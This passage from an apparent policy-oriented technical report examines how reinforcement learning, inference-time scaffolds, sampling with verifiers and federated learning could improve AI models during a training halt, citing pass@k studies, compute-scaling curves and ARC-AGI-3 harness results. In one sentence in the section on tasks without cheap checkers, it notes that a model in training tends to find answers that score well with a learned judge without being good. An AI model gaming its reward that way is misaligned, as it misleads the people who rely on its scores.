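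To see how this develops during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and 821 others.

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
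| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning with GRPO nearly tripled single-attempt accuracy on unfamiliar problems, but the share that the model could solve within 256 attempts fell by five percentage points. Five other algorithms gave much the same result. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve 23 and the trained model 19, all of which the base model could also solve. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

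Part of the decline in the table may come from training too long on too few problems. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the practice problems and by only 3 on the others. That looks more like memorisation than a limit on what reinforcement learning can teach.

Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* takes a similar view but is more optimistic. It compares a base model to the chassis and engine of a racing car, which a team keeps for the season while it improves everything else. Better post-training alone raised one small open model's average score from 35 to 48. If base models contain a great deal of unused ability, post-training could keep improving them for years, even if the base model limits how far it can go.

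### Longer training and new combinations of skills

Liu and colleagues disputed the ceiling in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Yue and colleagues had stopped at 450 steps. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ProRL run used about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours to train a model with only 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of reasoning tasks. Liu and colleagues reported solution strategies that the starting model had not shown, and found that the range of solvable problems grew most where the starting model was weak.

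A related report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), found that prolonged training produced gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% in logic puzzles. The much larger gain on puzzles suggests that the starting model had been trained on them least. However, that model was distilled from R1, a far stronger model, so it had already learned long reasoning. The averages also don't show whether training added new abilities or made existing ones more reliable.

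A model could also gain ability by combining skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning teaches this. In their test, a model must predict the result of transforming a string of letters. For example, if g doubles a string and f reverses it, then f(g(ab)) is baba. A model may know both operations and still fail to apply one after the other.

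*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) looked for the same effect in Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle problems with more numbers than those they had trained on, and expressions of unfamiliar shapes. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before lopsided ones, and stayed unreliable on expressions nested to the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c − d)).

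Results in mathematics were worse. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate skills often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed on problems that combined two. Their accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that called for a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that when supervised fine-tuning had included examples that chained two sub-problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve each sub-problem separately.

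Models get better at combined problems when they train on them directly rather than on ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of ordinary problems, in which the second needed the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the ordinary problems. The scores for a 30-billion-parameter model were 78% and 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practice on those skills alone may not be enough for combined tasks.

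These findings conflict less than they appear to. If a model never combines two skills, it earns no reward for combining them. If it sometimes completes a short chain of skills, training can strengthen that ability and extend it to longer chains. *Select and Improve* still contradicts Yuan and colleagues on whether the model needs worked examples first, perhaps because a model can more easily discover by chance how to combine operations on short strings. Developers in a halt should therefore collect long problems with checkable results, even though single-skill drills are easier to make.

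### Coverage rises on some tasks and falls on others

Experiments from 2026 suggest that the base model's abilities don't always limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, but they also confirm that ordinary training often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The choice of training problems also mattered, since adding 5,000 programming problems reversed the direction of the change in coverage on one programming benchmark.

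Cheng and colleagues then compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after training, using 16 answers per question from each version. Training reduced the average number of different approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question used. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a much faster binary search.

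That isn't proof of new approaches. If the base model uses an approach 1% of the time, a set of 16 samples will miss it in 85% of cases. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that training can raise or lower coverage at a given number of attempts just by changing how often a model picks strategies it already has.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly draws on existing ability. It identified 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Early training mainly taught the model the required answer format, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when the scoring ignored format. Grade-school problems are a weak test of the base model's limits, since a mathematics model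 is likely to solve nearly all of them given enough attempts.

*AuXSpec* (2026) provides better evidence for expansion. In it, a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 85.7% of about 300 problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed on only one that the starting model had solved. The starting model did worse with 256 attempts than the trained model did with 8. But the gap shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 points when attempts doubled from 128 to 256, so the starting model might have caught up after thousands.

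A few solutions from a teacher can also help a model learn from problems that otherwise give no training signal. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 across five models by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, 226 became solvable. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so there must also have been 38 cases in which a model could no longer solve a problem it had solved before.

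However, the baselines Cai and colleagues report are suspiciously low. DeepSeek had reported 86% on the 2024 AIME for the 8-billion-parameter model it distilled from the updated R1. Cai and colleagues measured 0% for the same model on the first attempt and 17% within 256 attempts. Their tests may have cut off its long answers, in which case some of the gain could come from learning to finish within the length limit.

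### What pass@k cannot settle

A model can reach a correct final answer without correct reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the correct one 64% of the time. To reduce this problem, Yue and colleagues removed 12 AIME questions that a model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the base model still overtook the trained one. They also read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of them.

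Even reading the solutions is not a perfect safeguard against lucky answers. In one AIME solution that Yue and colleagues print as a correct example from the base model, the model gives the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then the sum of 437 and 468 as 805 instead of 905. Its method is sound, and it reaches the right answer of 73 only because the two errors cancel out. Programming gives cleaner evidence, because code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance, and Yue and colleagues saw the base models catch up with the reinforcement-trained ones there too.

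Failing to solve a problem is even weaker evidence about a model's ability than solving it. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts in a test. A language model also gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so no answer is strictly impossible for it. The dispute is therefore about what a model can do within a realistic number of attempts.

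Training is useful however that dispute is resolved, because even strengthening existing abilities makes a model more reliable. Raising success on a task from 1% to 60% cuts the average number of attempts needed from 100 to fewer than two. An operator with a reliable checker could instead sample the base model many times, but most users have no checker and need the first answer to be right. Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes ten steps in a row 11% of the time. Raising per-step accuracy to 99% increases that to 90%.

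### Reward against compute

Khatri and colleagues measured how much further training helps as compute grows. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, largely on an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. The share of correct answers on problems held back from training followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ the starting score and A the upper limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Their best recipe had a limit of 0.61 and a B of about 2. With B at 2, training reaches 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. A curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the second half.

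The limit A depends on the recipe, the model and the set of problems. In one comparison, using higher-precision arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers also raised it. A much larger mixture-of-experts model from the Llama 4 family outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. During a halt, developers could still improve the recipe and the problems, but they could only choose among the base models they already had.

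An S-shaped formula has a limit built into it, so a good fit doesn't prove that the limit exists. Cheng and colleagues fitted both this curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two runs, and could hardly tell the fits apart. When they continued to step 350, at almost twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line and kept improving, while the run that mixed in programming levelled off.

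Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that the amount of compute needed for each gain matters more than where the limit lies. OpenAI's charts for o1 show that letting the model write 100 times as much text raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning therefore added about half as many points for each tenfold increase, and raising the score from 20% to 80% that way would take 10,000 times the compute. By this estimate, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves the score about as much as tripling the length of the model's reasoning.

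Like Epoch AI, Ord points out that early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning made up so little of it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord takes a chart from the launch of Grok 4 as a sign that xAI had already reached that point. He estimates that a gain the size of a full GPT generation would take about a million times more compute for reinforcement learning, which is infeasible.

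The million-fold figure combines several rough conversions, and OpenAI had removed the compute figures from its o1 charts. Ord's slopes also describe the methods of 2024 and 2025, and Khatri and colleagues show that a better recipe can get more from the same chips. Ord's argument about the small starting share is more robust.

### Large runs and small budgets

Successful runs so far have used anywhere from about one machine's worth of computing to a large cluster's. The third column shows how long each run would have taken on a single chip of the kind it used.

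| Run | Size | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone | 100,000 GPU-hours | 11.4 years |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 100,000 GPU-hours | 11.4 years |
| Khatri and colleagues, Llama 4 mixture-of-experts | 50,000 GPU-hours | 5.7 years |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 16,000 GPU-hours | 1.8 years |

In the data-centre case, developers could repeat or greatly exceed any of these. The R1-Zero run took 3.75% as much compute as V3's pretraining, nearly four times an allowance of one hundredth. If the chips performed as many operations per hour in both stages, the run used about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly over the draft agreement's ceiling for a single post-training run. The true figure is probably lower, because chips perform fewer operations per hour while generating answers than while training on them.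 Newer models have gone well beyond this scale. Khatri and colleagues cite more than a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 and a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

The commodity case allows much less reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues' main runs took 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 answers per problem, or about 1.6 million answers in total. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, one consumer graphics card would need about three months to do the arithmetic for the 14-billion-parameter model. In practice it would take longer, because generating text one token at a time leaves much of the card's speed unused. Owners could split the work of generating answers among many machines. Memory is less of an obstacle, because the rewards contain so little information that a small adapter can absorb it.

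Reinforcement learning can still make small models much better at narrow tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool, using one machine with four graphics processors. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 9% to between 27% and 31%, depending on the reward, and to 35% in the best run. Six of the seven tests came from outside the training data. Even in the best run, about two thirds of the answers did not match exactly, so the model is useful but not as capable as a large one.

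The experiment also showed how much the results of training on a small budget depend on the choice of reward. Rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results, even when the test counted only exact matches. Partial credit for overlapping words worked better, probably because a weak model often gets every answer in a group wrong, and partial credit still separates the better answers from the worse. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

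### Tasks without a cheap checker

Reinforcement learning depends on scoring millions of answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends checking answers with a program wherever possible, because a program is fast and almost free, and flattery doesn't affect its scores. Programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, or judge whether an essay is persuasive, a legal strategy wise or a research question worth asking. A business plan has a measurable result, but the result may take years to arrive, and nobody can run the same plan many times.

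Developers can replace the program that scores answers with a second model that has learned to predict human judgements. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) instead uses learned verification for tasks that lack an exact reference answer. A learned judge is only an approximation, and the model in training tends to find answers that score well without being good. Under a halt, the judges would also be adapted from existing models, so developers could not count on a stronger new model to catch what the old ones miss.

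Developers also cannot rely on progress in checkable subjects spreading to the rest. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, and on many tests outside mathematics one model improved while the other got worse. In the data-centre case, progress from reinforcement learning would therefore depend heavily on how quickly people could build good problems and checkers for each field. In the commodity case, volunteers could share those problems and checkers freely, but would have to choose a few narrow tasks for their limited compute.

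## What better use of a model adds without changing its weights

Without further training, people can use more computation for each answer and build better software around a model. These methods raised scores a great deal in the past, but developers have since trained many of them into their models. Extra computation also helps much less when nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

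The simplest method is to let a model write more intermediate steps before it answers. The model predicts each token from the text so far, including those steps, so a long chain lets it reuse earlier results, detect a mistake and start again. Adding more steps brings diminishing returns. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which ranks models on a set of puzzle games, plots each model's scores at several reasoning levels, and the curves typically flatten as thinking time increases.

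Repeated sampling produces many answers to one question, and a selection rule then picks one. A majority vote picks the most common final answer. Alternatively, a verifier, which can be a program or another model, scores every answer, and the system submits the highest-scoring one. A high pass@k doesn't help a user who can't tell which of the k answers is right.

### Tools, scaffolds and groups of models

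A tool takes a request written by the model, such as a calculation, a search query or Python code, and returns a result. The scaffold adds this result to the context, and the model continues. Retrieval works the same way, with documents as the result. Some models can also write tools for themselves. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra could run its own code in one set of games, and it wrote different programs for each game, including a maze solver and a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

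A scaffold is software that completes a whole task by calling the model many times. In its basic loop, it asks the model for the next step, carries out that step, adds the result to the context and repeats. Long tasks produce more text than the context can hold, so the scaffold also needs a way to keep important information, such as notes or a running summary.

More elaborate scaffolds search through alternatives. LATS, from 2023, has the model propose several continuations at each point, test them and reflect on the failures before choosing where to continue. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, compiles results for LATS on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. LATS raised GPT-3.5's score from 48% to 87% and GPT-4's from about 79% to 94%. It used about 168 times as much computation per problem as a single direct answer.

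Several models can also divide a task or vote on an answer. Voting helps most when the models fail on different problems, but they often fail on the same ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared how often Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B solved each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The models' success rates had a correlation of 0.80, so they mostly struggled with the same problems.

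Dividing the work among agents may be more promising. According to an August 2025 summary on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, many multi-agent systems depended on elaborate prompts, and developers will probably train agents to work together instead. They could still do this in the data-centre case, because it is post-training.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A better score in mathematics is hard to compare with a better score in factual recall. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such improvements into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of some technique. If a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is

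CEG = C′ / C

Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain.

One such small model was Toolformer, which had 6.7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 had taken about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Toolformer about 1.5 × 10²², so the gain on these tests was equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Toolformer did not improve significantly at translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

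In another case, a model wrote 100 solutions to a school mathematics problem, and a verifier chose the one it rated highest. With this help, a model of about 6 billion parameters beat one of 175 billion that had taken 26 times as much compute to train. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer then took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

Both examples include a little fine-tuning, while other techniques in the survey change only the prompt or the scaffold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the study, reports that a technique typically improves results on the relevant benchmarks as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. Some techniques gave gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training compute for less than 1% of the training cost. That cost excludes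 the extra computation needed to run the model, and the computation per answer can rise about a hundredfold.

These gains apply to particular benchmarks, often ones chosen by the technique's inventors. A gain can also be large because more training compute barely helps on that benchmark, which makes even a small improvement look equivalent to an enormous training run. The measure has no clear meaning for tasks that a model can't attempt without tools, such as browsing the web.

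The survey covers the models of its time, and its gains don't simply carry over to later ones. In 2022, prompting a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on several benchmarks. Lifland and colleagues cite later tests on better-trained models, where the gain was closer to 1.5 on several tasks. Reasoning models now write out their steps without being prompted to, and developers train models to use tools. A 2026 model already has much of the benefit of the 2023 techniques, so anyone adapting one after a halt would gain less from them.

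Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) shows how one of these techniques became part of the models. It estimates that reasoning models gained about tenfold over comparable earlier models on mathematics and science benchmarks. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half the gain came from training and half from longer answers, so each was worth roughly a factor of three. This split assumes that Claude 3.7 was Claude 3.5 with added reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined.

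### Do the gains multiply?

Lifland and colleagues tried to forecast how much an open or stolen model would improve as people kept finding new techniques for it. They sorted the techniques into five categories (tools, prompting, scaffolding, choice of solution and training data) and estimated the gain from each for an imagined average task. They then combined the categories, from the largest gain C₀ to the smallest C₄:

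total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

The gains multiply in full if M is 1, and only the largest category counts if M is 0. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6, largely by judgement, which gave a trend of about tenfold a year. A value of 0.3 would give about fourfold a year, and 0.8 about fortyfold.

Their estimates for late 2023 show how much the total depends on this choice. The gains for the five categories were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. The total is 169 if only the largest counts, about 45,000 with M at 0.6, and more than 860 million if all five multiply.

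The little evidence on combining techniques is mixed. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several facts, Lifland and colleagues estimate a gain of about 400 from LATS and about 4 from ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions. They estimate a gain of about 1,800 from using both, slightly more than the product of the separate gains. But these figures are very uncertain because they come from a line drawn through only two models' scores. For AlphaCode, a programming system, Davidson and colleagues report that the first five techniques its developers added raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.4%, and that the share was 12.2% after the sixth. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when several techniques serve the same task.

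The tenfold trend is also a poor guide to what would happen if training stopped, because it mixes techniques tested on different models and the computation spent on each answer was rising at the same time. There may also be a limit to how much a model can improve without changing its weights. Lifland and colleagues consider it practically impossible to make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, whatever anyone builds around it. They recommend testing combinations of techniques on one fixed model and measuring the scores directly, without converting them into equivalent amounts of compute.

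### One model, two scaffolds

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published results of such a test for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to discover both the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions that takes compared with people. The results cover two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other uses OpenAI's context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

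| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, at a lower cost. Context management cut token use by 49% across the pairings of game and reasoning level that Astra solved with both harnesses.

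OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the mechanism in July, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

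The 37-point gap between the two Astra scores shows that poor memory handling can hide much of what a model can do. It doesn't show progress over time, because both scores come from the same weights on the same day. But OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and summaries, so the better harness partly restored the conditions Astra was trained for. People who already use a model under those conditions won't get this gain. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work.

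A new model made a larger difference than the harness did. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The same article reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness Nvidia built. If the conditions were comparable, an outside company got that improvement from a model whose weights it could not change, which is closer to what people would attempt during a halt.

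### Where more attempts stop helping

Iyengar reports that with more samples, the share of MATH problems for which Llama 3 8B produced at least one correct answer rose to 98%. The accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain that the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more samples only make it more certain to win. They estimate that the vote settles within a few dozen samples.

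A verifier can do better, but its mistakes set a limit too. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. The chance that it accepts any given answer is then s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system submits a random accepted answer out of N attempts, Iyengar shows that

probability of success = (τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

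The second factor approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the share of accepted answers that are right, and more attempts don't raise it. If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the limit is 69% on a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, but only 16% on one that it solves 2% of the time, because wrong answers are then so common that they make up most of the accepted ones. Sampling with an imperfect verifier therefore helps least on the hardest problems. A verifier that never accepts a wrong answer removes this limit, but only a few fields, such as formal proof, have anything close to such a verifier.

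Adding more judges doesn't reliably solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Repeated attempts at the same problem also tend to fail together. On average, Llama 3 8B solved a MATH problem in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce a correct answer to 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

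*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested how much better use could raise open models' scores on a competition's 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with one H100 and a five-hour limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem eight times and could run Python code, and the final answer was chosen by a vote among the attempts. It averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 runs. Telling different attempts to use different strategies, such as starting from small cases or working backwards, didn't reliably help. The competition's organisers found that the model could solve about 45.5 problems within 20 attempts, so a better way of choosing among attempts might recover some of the difference.

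The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 with eight attempts. With 32 attempts, its score fell to 26 because each attempt had less time. The eight-problem gap between the two models was about four times the effect of most prompt changes.

Nitarach argues that varied prompts failed because the model's errors were already uncorrelated, and reports a negative correlation in all 19 cases that could be calculated. But those negative values are an artefact of the formula, which always gives −1/(N − 1) for a problem with N attempts, however many attempts are right. The competition scores don't depend on this formula, and they are good evidence that a larger model helped more than a cleverer prompt.

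### Heavy inference on one graphics card

For someone with a single card, the main drawback of extra attempts is the time they take. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) measured 57 tokens per second for Mistral 7B on an RTX 4060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured the speed of a 4-bit Qwen3-8B on newer cards. The table applies these speeds to answers of 23,000 tokens, the average the updated DeepSeek-R1 used per problem on the 2025 AIME.

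| Card and test | Tokens per second | One long answer | 64 long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4060 Ti, Mistral 7B | 57 | 6.7 minutes | 7.2 hours |
| RTX 5060 Ti, Qwen3-8B, 16,000-token context | 52 | 7.4 minutes | 7.9 hours |
| RTX 5090, Qwen3-8B, 16,000-token context | 232 | 1.7 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| RTX 5090, Qwen3-8B, 8,000-token context | 411 | 56 seconds | 1 hour |

The Qwen3 speeds are totals for the whole card, so a single answer may take longer than the table suggests if the tests ran several requests at once. A card is far more efficient when it runs many short requests together. In one such test, the RTX 5090 reached 4,678 tokens per second, which would produce 64 long answers in about five minutes. Long chains of reasoning would probably fill the card's memory before it could run that many at once, so an hour or two is more realistic.

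At the 239 watt-hours per million tokens measured on the RTX 5090, all 64 answers would use about 0.35 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about 7 cents at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. At 232 tokens per second, the card could generate about 870 long answers a day, enough for 64 attempts at each of 13 problems. That is practical for a few difficult problems left to run overnight, but too slow if a person has to wait for a scaffold to generate hundreds of long answers before they can continue working.

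A data centre could make the 64 attempts in parallel and finish in minutes, but choosing among them would be just as hard. In the commodity case, more memory is often the better investment. At 4 bits, gpt-oss-120b takes about 63 GB, so it fits on a 128 GB workstation but not on a gaming card. Nitarach's results suggest that the workstation's owner would gain more from running that model eight times than from running the smaller one 32 times.

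## Federated learning and what limits it

Someone who adapts a model at home can train it only on the data they have. Much useful text is on other people's phones, or in hospitals and companies that can't share it. Federated learning trains one shared model on such data without collecting it, so during a halt it could draw on text that pretraining never used. It doesn't avoid the memory limit, because in its ordinary form every device has to hold the whole model.

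### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging. It works in rounds:

1. A server picks a random share of the available devices, called clients, and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, often for several epochs.
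3. Each client sends back its new weights, but none of its data.
4. The server averages the weights, counting clients with more examples more heavily, and starts the next round with the result.

The average is

new weights = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

where wₖ stands for the weights from client k, nₖ for its number of examples, and n for the total number of examples in the round. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0.5. One phone has 300 examples and trains the weight to 0.8. Another has 100 examples and trains it to 0.4. The new weight is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

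If each client took only one step on all its data before uploading, the average would equal one step of ordinary training on the pooled data. But that would take a huge number of rounds, and phones upload slowly. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at most 1 MB per second and to join only a few rounds a day, while charging on free Wi-Fi. In their experiments, letting clients take many steps between uploads cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

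Federated learning was designed for data that are more useful than anything public but too private or too large to collect. Typed messages are a good example, because people write differently in chats than on Wikipedia. Nobody has to label the messages, since the next word a person types is the correct answer for the model to predict.

### A deployed system: Google's keyboard

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, was one of the first products to use federated learning. It had more than a billion installs in 2018, according to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), which also reports that a next-word model trained on users' phones did better than one trained on a server. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes the system behind it, which can also use clicks to learn how to rank suggestions. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) applies the approach to finding words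 that people type but the keyboard's dictionary lacks. A frozen model would increasingly miss this kind of recent information.

Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) report in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* that a typical training round uses hundreds to thousands of phones. The largest models they list have only about 3 million parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model is more than 2,500 times as large, so Gboard's success shows that coordinating phones works at scale but provides little evidence about whether federated learning works for models that large.

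### Clients with different data

A phone's data reflect one person's habits, and long local training pulls the model towards those habits. Suppose two clients have the same number of examples. The first client's loss is (w − 1)², lowest at w = 1, and the second's is 9w², lowest at w = 0. The average of the two losses is lowest at w = 0.1, because the second client's loss rises faster away from its minimum. If both clients train until they reach their own minimum, the server averages 1 and 0 and gets 0.5 in every round. The average loss is 1.25 at w = 0.5, compared with 0.45 at w = 0.1.

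Researchers call this client drift. Shorter local training reduces it, but clients must upload more often. McMahan and colleagues found that federated averaging worked well with uneven and differing data in their tests, which used much smaller models than today's.

### Clients that disappear

Phones can drop out of a training round when they lose their connection, run out of battery or are picked up by their owners. If each of 100 phones has a 99% chance of finishing a round, all of them finish only 37% of the time, so the server has to continue without the missing ones.

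The phones missing from training are often not a random sample, so their absence can skew the data as well as reduce it. McMahan and colleagues point out that speakers of American and British English plug in their phones at different times, so a server that trains at one time of day may receive most of its updates from one group. Phones with too little memory for the model never take part, which leaves out their owners.

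### Leaks, secret sums and noise

Keeping data on the device doesn't by itself keep them private, because the update sent to the server is computed from them. In a simple model with one group of weights per word, training changes only the weights for words in the user's text, so the update reveals which words the text contains. Updates to more complex models leak information too. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) used updates to Gboard's next-word model to recover words that people had typed, and often their order. Training on small batches and adding noise on the phone did not prevent this.

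Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. In a simplified version, two phones whose updates are 3 and 5 agree on a secret random number, say 17. One adds it and sends 20, while the other subtracts it and sends −12. Neither number alone reveals anything useful about the updates, but their sum is 8, the correct total. If the second phone drops out, the 17 no longer cancels, so real protocols need a way to remove the random numbers left over from missing phones. The method also assumes the server follows the protocol.

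Secure aggregation protects the updates but not the finished model, which may have memorised someone's password or address. Differential privacy addresses this by limiting how much one person's data can affect the model. In Gboard's version, the finished model has to be statistically similar whether or not a given user took part. The server typically does this by shrinking any update above a set size and adding random noise to the total.

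The noise hurts small groups of clients most. If each update has a size of at most 1 and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 10, the noise in the average is 0.1 with 100 clients but only 0.001 with 10,000. The overall noise also grows with the number of weights trained. With the same limit on update size, it is about 14 times as large for all 8 billion weights as for an adapter with 40 million parameters.

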